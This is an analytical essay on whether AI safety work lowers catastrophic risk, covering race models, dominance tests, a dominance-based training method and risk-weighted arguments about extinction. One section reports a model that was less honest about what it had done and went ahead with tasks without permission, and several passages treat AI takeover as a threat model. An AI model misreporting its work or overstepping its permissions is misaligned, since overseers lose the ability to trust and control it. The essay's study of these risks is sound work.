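Even partial compensation can greatly increase the diverted share, λ. Suppose the original 20% risk was entirely a risk of failure, and the remaining 10% consists of a 9.5% risk of failure and a 0.5% risk of a worst future. At an unchanged pace, the risk of failure falls by 10.5 points and the risk of a worst future rises by half a point, so λ is about 4.8%. If the developer instead makes 1.5 deployments a year, the annual risk of failure is about 13.9% and that of a worst future about 0.7%. Total risk is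 still well below 20%, but λ has risen to about 12%, because the faster pace increases the risk of a worst future and leaves the risk of failure only 6.1 points below its original level. The fussy utilitarian of the first section, who valued flawed survival at +5, would have broken even at the old pace but loses at the new one.

Going faster doesn't always raise risk, however. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates two dangers in the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. State hazard accumulates each month that people use a model of a given capability. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties. Going slower means reaching each level with more safety knowledge, but also spending more months there. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. If state hazard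 were 0.5 percentage points a month, doubling the period to 36 months would add roughly nine points, so the delay would lower total risk only if the extra knowledge cut step hazard by more than that. If it cut step hazard by less, greater speed would lower risk (∂r/∂a would be negative), and developers who spent added safety on speed would reduce risk further.

### A race in which safety research raises the risk

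In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show how the harmful case can arise even when both rivals understand the risks. Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up one level in each period. A state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or (from level 2) use a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. The reason to wait is that the technology is perfectly safe at level 3.

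If there is a disaster, both sides lose 1. Otherwise the winner loses nothing and the loser loses e, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. They assume e is below 1, so both sides would rather lose the race than share a disaster. Where several outcomes are stable, the researchers use the least dangerous one.

In one of the paper's examples, e is 0.3 and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. One state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and each has a 25% chance per period of learning more. The paper reports how the two states behave at different levels of risk. The last column of the table gives the total, calculated from the paper's parameters.

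| Risk per use of the most powerful version | What the two states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version | About 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; if tied, both use the most powerful | About 9% |
| 16% | Both use their most powerful version at once | About 17% |
| Just over 5% | The same | About 5% |

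Researchers who cut the risk per use from 25% to 16% would thus make a disaster about four times as likely. Both states had held off using the most powerful version because of the 25% risk, but 16% isn't enough to deter them. Once both are using it, further safety work reduces total risk again, though in this example even a cut to just over 5% doesn't quite restore the original level.

Safety research is more likely to help when the rivals are bitter enemies. They already use their most powerful versions of the technology, even when these are very dangerous, so they have no caution left to give up. Even so, greater enmity never lowers the risk of disaster in the model, and often raises it. Safety research also helps if the technology is already fairly safe, or if the advance is large enough to get past the range where added safety raises the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers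 could sometimes hold back small advances until they add up to a large one, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead. The main results hold when the model includes more competitors, or when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

How often this happens outside the model is much less certain. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a related model by the same three researchers and two colleagues. In that model, competition can erase all the benefit of a safety breakthrough, but a net increase in risk requires restrictive assumptions, and the announcement calls it "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Safety improvements in that model always reduce risk if companies are already pushing performance as far as they can. In both models, small safety advances do the least good among developers who are already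 somewhat careful.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition drives the haste. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponents' previous choices, so one reckless player could make the other reckless. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the choices.

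The model assumes that e is below 1, meaning that each side would rather lose than share a disaster. This leaves out a government that would prefer a shared disaster to losing, perhaps because it expects its rival to use obedient AI to set up a permanent dictatorship. Such a government would have even less reason to wait. The model also has only one kind of disaster. If a technique made failure less likely but the worst futures more likely, both states would see it as a pure safety improvement and might speed up because of it.

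### Safety that is just good enough to sell

Alignment research can also speed up deployment by making a product usable. Ben Garfinkel's example is a robot that cleans houses. Nobody would want one in their home until engineers could convey to it what counts as cleaning and what it must not throw away or break. Garfinkel sees this as good news, because companies have to do some alignment work before they can sell such products.

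A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum for a "premortem" of alignment research, an exercise in which people imagine that a project has failed and ask why, suggests that mediocre safety work can do more harm than none. Weak alignment methods may be enough to make a weak system sellable, such as a robot that avoids breaking vases. The profits then pay for more capable systems, and developers apply the same methods to them even though the methods are no longer adequate. Without the early safety work, there would have been no product to sell. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises the same possibility for states, which could repurpose a shared safety advance to make their own systems fit for deployment.

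The premortem also suggests that an auditor interview members of alignment projects in confidence and publish only a few facts about each project: whether it has a process for managing accidental harm, whether an outsider has checked that process, whether the project has ever dropped work because of it, whether dangerous capabilities were the reason, and whether the auditor thinks the project does more good than harm. Staff might describe their own projects too favorably, but a project that has never dropped anything still hasn't shown that its process works.

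This argument is weaker now that companies can sell AI to the public. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI products, so a modest improvement in safety opens few new markets. The argument is stronger for uses that customers still refuse because they don't trust the system, such as letting an AI run a company's computers unattended.

### What safety tests did to releases in 2026

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch by October, because of internal test results. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the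 week before and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

Anthropic followed on November 30. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". News reports differ on what the company delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training. A company that delays only the release can keep using the model to build the next one.

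In these cases, bad results slowed developers down, which is evidence against the view that competitive pressure always outweighs safety concerns. Risk compensation is the opposite effect, in which good results speed developers up. A rule that ties a developer's pace to its safety progress implies both effects, so if Anthropic follows such a rule, a′(s) is positive by design.

That can be harmful if the rule limits the risk of each release but not the total risk per year. Suppose a developer releases a model as soon as its risk of catastrophe falls to 1%, and better techniques let it reach that bar twice a year instead of once. Each release is as risky as before, so the annual risk roughly doubles to 2%, and the developer has used the whole safety gain to move faster. This is still far better than releasing two models a year with no bar and a 5% risk each. A limit on the total annual risk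 would prevent the increase, because a developer that doubled its pace would have to halve the risk of each release.

Nobody has measured how strongly good safety test results speed up releases. Developers announce delays, but rarely announce that a model is coming out early because its tests went well. Researchers could estimate the effect if companies recorded a planned release date before safety testing began and published it alongside the actual date.

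What the tests cover also matters. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on deception and on staying within its permissions, both of which bear on whether an AI might take control. A technique that fixed those two faults would have removed OpenAI's stated reasons for holding the model back, even if it did nothing about reversed signs or mistaken ideas of what makes a mind happy.

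## Testing whether the intervention dominates doing nothing

After accounting for near misses, who would control an obedient AI, and developers' haste, an assessor can estimate the probability of each future with and without the intervention. Comparing the two sets of probabilities normally requires assigning a value to each future, and people disagree wildly about those values. In some cases, however, the intervention is at least as good as doing nothing for every set of values that ranks the futures in the same order. It then dominates doing nothing, and an assessor can recommend it without settling how bad the worst future is.

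"Doing nothing" means going without this intervention while everyone else carries on. The baseline is therefore a forecast that includes other people's future alignment work and the risks they will take.

### First-order dominance

Let F(t) be the probability that the world with the intervention turns out to be worth t or less, and G(t) the same probability for the world without it. These are cumulative probabilities, because each one adds up the chances of every future at or below t. The intervention has first-order dominance over doing nothing if

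F(t) ≤ G(t) for every t, and F(t) < G(t) for at least one t.

The intervention dominates doing nothing if it is at least as likely to produce an outcome that meets any given standard, and more likely for at least one standard. With four classes of future, the intervention must not make a worst future more likely, raise the combined chance of a worst future or failure, or make a good future less likely. It must also improve at least one of these three probabilities.

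Suppose an intervention lowers the chance of failure from 50% to 30%. The table compares a clean version, which leaves the chance of a worst future unchanged, with a leaky version, which raises it by one percentage point. The figures in brackets are cumulative.

| Future | Doing nothing | Clean intervention | Leaky intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst future | 1% (1%) | 1% (1%) | 2% (2%) |
| Failure | 50% (51%) | 30% (31%) | 30% (32%) |
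| Flawed survival | 29% (80%) | 39% (70%) | 38% (70%) |
| Good future | 20% (100%) | 30% (100%) | 30% (100%) |

The clean version dominates doing nothing, because its cumulative probabilities are equal in the top row and lower in the next two. The leaky version doesn't, because its top-row probability is 2%, against 1% for doing nothing. Of the twenty percentage points it moves out of failure, one goes to worst futures, so its diverted share λ is 5%, the same as for the laboratory's technique in the first section. Doing nothing doesn't dominate the leaky version either, because its chance of failure or worse is 51%, against 32% for the leaky version, so first-order dominance doesn't rank the two.

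To see why the exact values drop out, divide the climb from a worst future to a good one into three steps. Let a be the step from a worst future up to failure, b the step from failure up to flawed survival, and c the step from there to a good future. The change in expected value is the size of each step times the change in the probability of getting past it:

Clean: 0 × a + 0.20 × b + 0.10 × c

Leaky: −0.01 × a + 0.19 × b + 0.10 × c

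The classes run from bad to good, so the steps can't be negative and the clean version can't lower expected value. Somebody who cares only about avoiding the worst futures would set b and c to zero and be indifferent to the clean version, and everyone else would favor it. Whether the leaky version is better than doing nothing depends on how large a is compared with b and c, which is what people disagree about.

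### Why passing settles the matter

Attitudes to risk don't change this result. Economists describe a person's attitude to risk with a utility function, which converts the value of an outcome into how strongly that person wants it. A cautious person's function is steeper at low values, so losses count for more than equal gains. This changes the sizes of a, b and c but not their signs. Leshno and Levy (2002) explain in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* that one option first-order dominates another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high for everyone whose utility never falls as value rises.

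Tarsney (2019) notes in *Exceeding Expectations* that the best-known rivals to expected utility theory also respect dominance, including Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which can give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. He knows of no widely discussed theory of how people should choose that permits choosing a dominated option. The original version of prospect theory, which describes how people do choose, allowed such choices, and a later version replaced it largely for that reason.

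Tarsney illustrates the principle with a coin toss. One ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket pays nothing on heads, but it dominates because it has the same 50% chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the second ticket's chances would be the same if it paid on heads instead, and it would then be at least as good as the first whichever way the coin landed. For any outcome someone hopes to get from a dominated option, the option that dominates it is at least as likely to produce one that good.

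An intervention can likewise dominate doing nothing and still make some worlds worse. The clean version might turn would-be takeovers with a combined probability of 0.5% into near misses, while preventing equally probable takeovers in which an AI would have tormented people to carry out a threat. The chance of a worst future stays at 1%, but it now comes from different worlds. Some people will object that the developers would have caused the near misses. Tarsney's argument assumes that the value assigned to an outcome captures everything that matters about it, so an assessor who thinks causing a terrible future is worse than letting one happen has to give the near misses a lower value. The clean version might then no longer dominate doing nothing.

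The test also doesn't settle which futures belong in which class, so people will agree on its result only if they rank the futures in the same order. Tomasik's made-up scores, for example, rank a future under human-inspired AI slightly below one under an uncontrolled AI. Anyone who accepts those scores would move most of the twenty points to the top row of the table.

### What a four-row table can hide

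The class of worst futures ranges from a permanent dictatorship slightly worse than a gentle takeover to a hell in which an AI with reversed values has filled the universe with suffering. Suppose the 1% chance of a worst future in the baseline consists of 0.9% for dictatorships and 0.1% for hells, and the clean intervention changes these to 0.8% and 0.2%. The total is still 1%, so the table looks the same. But the probability of a future as bad as a hell has doubled, so the intervention no longer dominates. An assessor who has time to refine only one row should refine the row for worst futures.

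Differences within the failure row are less of a problem. If alignment work mostly prevents the milder takeovers, the average takeover becomes worse. But the intervention still passes the dominance test if a better outcome replaces each takeover it prevents, because the probability of an outcome at or below any given level of value does not rise.

The test also requires that a good future not become less likely, which is easy to overlook. An intervention that prevents takeovers by freezing today's institutions in place might change the baseline probabilities to 1%, 30%, 51% and 18%. Failure would be twenty percentage points less likely and the worst futures no more likely, but the intervention would still fail the test because it lowers the chance of a good future. Someone who values a good future a thousand times as much as flawed survival would prefer to do nothing.

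### Second-order dominance

That optimist is willing to accept more failure for a better chance of something wonderful. An assessor who is prepared to ignore risk-seekers can use a weaker test. The intervention has second-order dominance over doing nothing if, for every x,

∫ F(t) dt ≤ ∫ G(t) dt, with both integrals running from the lowest possible value up to x,

and the inequality is strict for at least one x. This holds exactly when everyone who prefers more value and is not risk-seeking would accept the intervention over doing nothing. The integrals keep a running total from the bottom of the scale, so an advantage among the bad futures can make up for a shortfall among the good ones, but not the other way around.

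To use this test, one has to put numbers on the futures. Let a worst future be worth −1, failure 0, flawed survival 0.1 and a good future 1. Now suppose a cautious intervention rules out worst futures altogether and slightly reduces failure, at the cost of one point of probability for a good future, so that the chances are 0%, 45%, 36% and 19%. It fails at first order because a good future has become less likely. Its running total works out as follows:

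1. Between −1 and 0, the cumulative probability is 0% instead of 1%, a gain of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.
2. Between 0 and 0.1, it is 45% instead of 51%, which adds 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006.
3. Between 0.1 and 1, it is 81% instead of 80%, which takes away 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.

The total peaks at 0.016, ends at 0.007 and never drops below zero, so the cautious intervention has second-order dominance over doing nothing. However, this result depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If a good future were worth 2, the last stretch would subtract 0.019, the total would end at −0.003, and the intervention would no longer dominate at second order. First-order dominance holds whatever the values are, as long as the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

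The leaky intervention also fails the weaker test. Between −1 and 0 its cumulative probability is 2% instead of 1%, so its running total starts with a loss of 0.01, which violates the inequality. Economists define third-order dominance and higher orders by integrating again, which narrows the group of decision makers who have to agree. But each integral starts from the bottom of the scale, where the leaky intervention has twice the baseline's cumulative probability. It therefore fails at every order, as does any other intervention that makes the worst outcome even slightly more likely.

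### Why variance is the wrong test

An intervention that stakes the future on powerful AI can dominate doing nothing even if it increases the variance of outcomes. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and investors often use it to measure risk. With the values above, the clean intervention raises the variance from about 0.165 to about 0.206 and still dominates doing nothing. The variance rises because 79% of the baseline's probability lies at 0 or 0.1, near the bottom of the scale, and the intervention moves ten percentage points of probability to a good future far from those values. Low variance doesn't make a future good either, since the variance would be zero if extinction were certain.

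Variance can also mislead in the opposite direction, as the table shows. The gamble and the muddle are invented interventions with the same average value as doing nothing.

| Option | Worst, failure, flawed, good | Average | Variance | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 1%, 50%, 29%, 20% | 0.219 | 0.165 | |
| Clean | 1%, 30%, 39%, 30% | 0.329 | 0.206 | Dominates at first order |
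| Gamble | 2%, 48%, 29%, 21% | 0.219 | 0.185 | Doing nothing dominates it at second order |
| Muddle | 2%, 21%, 59%, 18% | 0.219 | 0.158 | Neither dominates |

The muddle turns many failures and a few good futures into flawed survival. It has lower variance than the baseline but doubles the chance of a worst future. Someone who wanted above all to avoid a worst future, and used variance to measure that risk, would wrongly choose the muddle.

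Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, developed an alternative to variance for comparing risk. They considered four definitions of what makes one gamble riskier than another with the same average: it is the other gamble with random noise added, every risk-averse person prefers the other gamble, it has more probability in its tails, or it has a higher variance. They proved that the first three definitions rank gambles in the same way and that variance ranks them differently. When two gambles have the same average and neither is riskier by the first three definitions, some risk-averse people will prefer one and some the other. This is the case with the muddle and doing nothing, even though one has a higher variance.

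Their theory is based on the mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution to both tails without changing the average. The gamble in the table, for example, takes two points of probability from failure (takeover), worth 0, and gives one to a worst future at −1 and one to a good future at +1. No risk-averse person gains from this gamble, even though its variance is lower than that of the clean intervention, which every risk-averse person should accept.

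Mean-preserving spreads also help to explain why the leaky intervention is so hard to judge. It is equivalent to making two changes to the baseline. The first is the gamble, which the clean intervention doesn't involve, and it gives chances of 2%, 48%, 29% and 21%. The second moves eighteen percentage points from failure, half to flawed survival and half to a good future, which gives 2%, 30%, 38% and 30%. Everyone likes the second change, but a risk-averse assessor dislikes the first, so whether the intervention is better than doing nothing depends on how strongly the assessor dislikes risk.

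### When an option almost dominates

Strict dominance is a very demanding standard. Leshno and Levy describe a choice between one dollar for certain and a gamble that pays a million dollars 99% of the time and nothing 1% of the time. The gamble doesn't dominate the dollar, because it is more likely to leave a person with nothing. Someone who had no use for money beyond the first dollar would rationally turn it down. They doubt that any such person exists, and they object to rejecting a conclusion that all real investors would accept because an imaginary one would not. Similarly, an intervention that raised the chance of a good future from 20% to 98% would not dominate doing nothing if it also raised the chance of a worst future from 1% to 1.0001%.

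No experiment could rule out such a small increase. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral, 2024) explains that data cannot prove strict dominance, because almost any pair of distributions where one dominates the other is arbitrarily close to a pair where it doesn't. The usual tests assume dominance and look for evidence against it, so an option may pass only because there was too little data to detect a violation. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the same difficulty with limited samples, since one has to show an advantage at every point of the distribution at once. In the simulated-worlds experiment proposed earlier, detecting a rise in disastrous near misses from 1% to 1.01% would take about 16 million copies of a model in each group, compared with about 7,700 for a rise to 1.5%.

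Leshno and Levy's solution is almost stochastic dominance. It allows the intervention's cumulative probability to rise above the baseline's in places, as long as the area where this happens is small. If F is the cumulative distribution with the intervention and G the one without it, the condition is

(area where F lies above G) ≤ ε × (total area between F and G)

where ε is a tolerance below one half. For the leaky intervention, F lies above G only between −1 and 0, by one percentage point, so the violating area is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Between 0 and 0.1, F is 19 points lower, which gives an area of 0.019. Between 0.1 and 1, it is ten points lower, which gives 0.09. The total is 0.119, so the violation ratio is 0.01/0.119, or about 8%. An assessor who tolerates 10% would say that the leaky intervention almost dominates doing nothing, and one who tolerates 5% would not.

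The tolerance, ε, determines whose preferences the assessor leaves out. Leshno and Levy show that almost dominance at ε means agreement among everyone whose utility function is at most (1/ε) − 1 times as steep at its steepest point as at its flattest. Setting ε to the leaky intervention's ratio of 8.4% gives a limit of 10.9. Somebody who weighs a unit of loss below failure up to 10.9 times as heavily as a unit of gain above it should therefore accept the leaky intervention, and somebody who weighs the loss more heavily might not.

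These figures assume that a worst future is as bad as a good future is good. The violating area grows in proportion to how bad a worst future is, and the rest of the area stays the same.

| Value of a worst future | Violating area | Total area | Violation ratio | Steepness limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.119 | 8% | 10.9 |
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.129 | 16% | 5.5 |
| −5 | 0.05 | 0.159 | 31% | 2.2 |
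| −10 | 0.10 | 0.209 | 48% | 1.1 |
| −100 | 1.00 | 1.109 | 90% | None |

At −10, someone with almost any aversion to risk would reject the leaky intervention. As ε approaches one half, Leshno and Levy's rule becomes a comparison of expected values, so a ratio above 50% means that the intervention is worse on average. At −100, doing nothing almost dominates the intervention, with a violation ratio of about 10%. So almost dominance requires the assessor to judge how bad the worst futures are, which strict dominance did not.

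Choosing ε is also difficult. Leshno and Levy say the choice is subjective and suggest finding a reasonable value by experiment. One could offer people a gamble that narrowly fails to dominate its alternative, increase its top prize until 95% of them choose it, and calculate the violation ratio at that point. This makes sense for investments, where the people the rule excludes are hypothetical, but here they include actual participants in the debate. A strict negative utilitarian, who sees no value in happy lives, is close to the investor who has no use for a second dollar. Their utility function is nearly flat above failure, so the rule would exclude it as extreme for any useful ε, and the test couldn't show that they are wrong.

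Leshno and Levy's main application also depends on repetition. They use their rule to defend the common advice that long-term investors should hold more stocks. In their example, stocks can do worse than bonds in any single year, but over many years the violation ratio shrinks toward zero because the good years outweigh the bad ones. A lasting future happens only once, so no later rounds could make up for a hell.

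Almost dominance is still useful if the assessor reports the smallest ε for which the condition holds, rather than a pass or a fail, because readers can then apply their own tolerance. Baíllo and colleagues call this value the minimum violation ratio and show how to estimate it from samples, and *Almost Dominance* (2023) proposes a similar coefficient. The version for risk-averse decision makers needs more care, because *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gives a counterexample to Leshno and Levy's theorem about it and corrects the definition. This problem does not affect the first-order version used here.

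### Building dominance into training

Some researchers now use dominance to train models as well as to compare them. An existing method, Safe RLHF, uses one model to score a chatbot's replies for helpfulness and another to score them for harmfulness. It makes the chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness score below a limit. An average can hide a few terrible replies among many harmless ones, so *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) replaces the limit with a constraint based on first-order dominance. This approach, called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), aims to make the trained model's harmfulness scores lower than a reference model's across the whole distribution.

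Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of a model's replies do not exceed, so that Q(0.99) marks off the costliest 1%. RAD requires that

∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ, with q running from 0 to 1.

The integral adds up the improvements wherever the new model is less costly than the reference model, and counts zero wherever it is more costly. Training has to bring this total up to κ, which the researchers set at 10. Suppose every reply from the reference model costs 0, while the new model's replies cost −12 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the other 1%. The total is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, so the new model satisfies the constraint despite a far worse tail. Cutting the worst cost from 1,000 to 500 would not change the total.

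Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge the gap by guaranteeing lower risk only "provided reverse violations vanish", and they report that these violations typically approach zero during training. They also let developers give more weight to costly replies, for example by counting only the costliest tenth, but that doesn't close the gap either. In the example, nine tenths of that group still improve by 12, so the weighted total is 10.8 and the new model passes again. A constraint that enforced dominance would require that the new model not be worse anywhere, instead of requiring a minimum improvement where it is better.

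The method did fairly well in tests. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of replies that people rated for helpfulness and harm. The cost model judged 55% of replies safe after ordinary fine-tuning, 93% after Safe RLHF and between 88% and 97% for the seven versions of RAD. The version that counted only the highest-cost tenth of replies did best, although its average cost was higher than that of Safe RLHF. The version that weighted all replies equally, which is closest to plain first-order dominance, reached 92%. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, another AI judged this equal-weight version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 38% of comparisons and more harmful in 40%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving extra weight to the highest-cost replies.

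The cost distribution covers individual replies to individual prompts, scored by a model trained on human ratings. It leaves out sequences of actions, the combined effect of millions of copies of the chatbot, its theft, whatever its owners might order it to do, and harms that the raters did not recognize, such as a subtly wrong idea of what makes a mind happy. Even disasters caused by a single reply are hard to include if they are rare, because a one-in-a-million reply will almost never appear in a training batch. The comparison is with the same model before safety training, not with a world in which nobody used the technique. An assessor could reasonably take a good result as evidence that a chatbot will do less everyday harm, but it provides very little evidence about the top row of the table.

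## Choosing when neither option dominates

Dominance can't settle whether to use the leaky intervention, which cuts the chance of failure from 50% to 30% but doubles the chance of a worst future from 1% to 2%. An assessor must also estimate numerically how bad the worst futures are. Some philosophers would let the assessor give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. In at least one model, a moderate degree of this risk aversion makes human extinction preferable to survival.

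### The break-even share

Set the value of failure at 0. Let v be the average value of the rescued futures other than worst futures, and let −h be the value of a worst future. Of the probability that leaves failure, a share 1 − λ gains v and a share λ loses h. The intervention raises expected value if (1 − λ)v is greater than λh, which is the same as

λ < v / (v + h)

For the leaky intervention, λ is 1/20. Of the other nineteen percentage points it moves out of failure, nine go to flawed survival (worth 0.1) and ten go to good futures (worth 1). That makes v equal to 10.9/19, or about 0.57. The condition becomes h < 10.9, so the intervention helps if a worst future is less than 10.9 times as bad as a good one is good. The fussy utilitarian's limit of 4.8% in the first section comes from the same formula, with v = 5 and h = 100.

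How much probability the intervention moves affects how much good it does, but not whether it passes. λ can also include worst futures, such as the coups discussed earlier, that the intervention causes in worlds that would have avoided a takeover anyway. The formula still holds if those worlds would otherwise have been about as good as the rescued ones.

Because h is an average over all the worst futures, rare hells can raise it greatly. Suppose nine in ten of the worst futures are dictatorships as bad as a good future is good, and the tenth is a hell a hundred times as bad. Then h is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, and the leaky intervention exactly breaks even. An assessor who considered only the typical worst future would have used h = 1 and thought the choice was easy.

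### When suffering counts for more

Many people think that great suffering is worse than great happiness is good. Suppose someone multiplies all suffering by a weight w. It then matters whether failure contains suffering too, so it helps to measure values from an empty universe instead of from failure. If failure contains an amount of suffering f, and the rescued futures other than worst futures contain none, the intervention helps if

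λ < (v + wf) / (v + wh)

The table gives the largest acceptable diverted share for the leaky intervention's v of 0.57, with h = 1.

| Weight on suffering | Failure contains no suffering | Failure contains a tenth as much as a worst future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 43% |
| 5 | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 11% |
| Only suffering counts | 0% | 10% |

The middle column falls toward zero, so anyone who weighs suffering more than 10.9 times as heavily as happiness will reject the leaky intervention. The right-hand column never drops below f/h, here 10%, and the leaky intervention passes in every row. So for someone with a strongly suffering-focused view, the amount of suffering in a takeover matters more than the exact weight they give to suffering.

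The assumption that rescued futures contain no suffering favors the intervention. By Tomasik's made-up scores, an ordinary rescued future would contain slightly more suffering than failure, so a strict negative utilitarian who accepted those scores would reject the intervention even if λ were zero.

### Caution about gambles

Both formulas multiply each value by its probability. Someone can reject that procedure and still value every outcome as other people do. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and the two are equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but it seems reasonable for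 her to choose the first.

Diminishing pleasure might explain the bird example, since the hundredth bird may really please her less than the first, but it can't explain the Allais paradox, in which people choose between lotteries. Most prefer $1 million for certain to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million be greater than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the second requires that it be smaller, so no set of utilities satisfies both.

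The philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), permits both preferences. It multiplies each step up from the worst outcome by the probability of climbing it, as in the previous section, but first transforms the probabilities with a risk function R. For four outcomes with utilities u₁ to u₄, from worst to best,

REU = u₁ + R(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + R(p₄)(u₄ − u₃)

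where p₂ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the second, and so on. R rises continuously from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. If R(x) = xᵏ with k above 1, the person is cautious, because R shrinks the chance of climbing each step. Sheila should take the 49 birds if k is above about 1.03. With k = 1.5, she would accept as few as 36 for certain.

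The rule is controversial. *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2020) defends it against Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who had both argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. Pettigrew has since used the rule to argue against longtermists.

### Pettigrew's argument for a quiet end

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can keep the money, give it to a Happy Future Fund that works to prevent extinction, or give it to a Quiet End Foundation that works toward a painless end for humanity. There are four possible futures. One unit of utility is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure.

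| Future | What happens | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | Ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | Humanity lasts long at a mediocre level, or less long at a happier one | 10¹¹ | Just under 99% |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | Ten billion people at a time suffer unremittingly for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

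Pettigrew grants longtermists that the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one. They point to how much human well-being has improved over the past thousand years.

The Happy Future Fund slightly lowers the probability of extinction and raises the probabilities of the other three outcomes in proportion to their existing size. The Quiet End Foundation does the reverse. Pettigrew's text gives the size of the shift as one in ten thousand, but his formulas and table use 1/10⁵, or one in a hundred thousand. He must have intended the smaller figure, because it produces his result that the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected utility, while the larger would produce ten billion. The error doesn't affect the ranking, because a larger shift increases the gains and losses by the same factor.

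The Happy Future Fund easily passes the break-even formula, since its diverted share is about one in ten million and the largest acceptable share is about one in a hundred thousand. Under Buchak's rule with k = 1.5, however, it fails. The table, calculated from Pettigrew's figures, breaks down the effect of a donation to the fund in millions of units.

| Future | Change in expected utility | Change in REU, k = 1.5 |
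|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Middling | +1 | +1.5 |
| Extinction | About 0 | About 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10 | −15.2 |
| Total | +1,001 | −8.9 |

A donation to the Quiet End Foundation has almost exactly the opposite effect, so it now ranks first and the Happy Future Fund last.

The degree of caution at which the ranking reverses is easy to estimate. Let p be the probability of the long happy future and s that of the long miserable one. Under Buchak's rule with R(x) = xᵏ, the happy future gets a weight of pᵏ, and the miserable one gets 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, which is very close to ks when s is tiny. Now let the fund raise both p and s by the same small fraction δ. The weight on the happy future rises by kδpᵏ and the weight on the miserable one by kδs. Since the two futures are equally far from zero, the fund does harm on balance once s exceeds pᵏ:

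10⁻⁷ > (10⁻⁵)ᵏ, so k > 7/5 = 1.4

Counting the small gain from middling futures moves the threshold to about 1.41. Pettigrew describes people with k around 1.5 as only moderately risk-averse.

Judging from the table, the ranking reverses mainly because the rule gives so little weight to improving a one-in-100,000 chance, rather than because of fear of a terrible future. Going from expected utility to k = 1.5 makes the loss from misery one and a half times as large, but it divides the gain from happiness by more than 200.

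Pettigrew varied most of his assumptions. Counting animals and digital minds doesn't help the Happy Future Fund, because they could suffer in the miserable future as well as flourish in the happy one. Art and science might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. But the Quiet End Foundation still wins at k = 1.5 if art and science multiply the happy future's value by 2.5, and at k = 1.6 if they multiply it by 8. The result is also the same whether the initial chance of extinction is 1 in 100 or 1 in 6. Pettigrew considers the view that humanity's existence is good in itself, which would add value even to the miserable future, but rejects it because he thinks people matter for what they can do, such as love one another and make art, which they never do in the miserable future.

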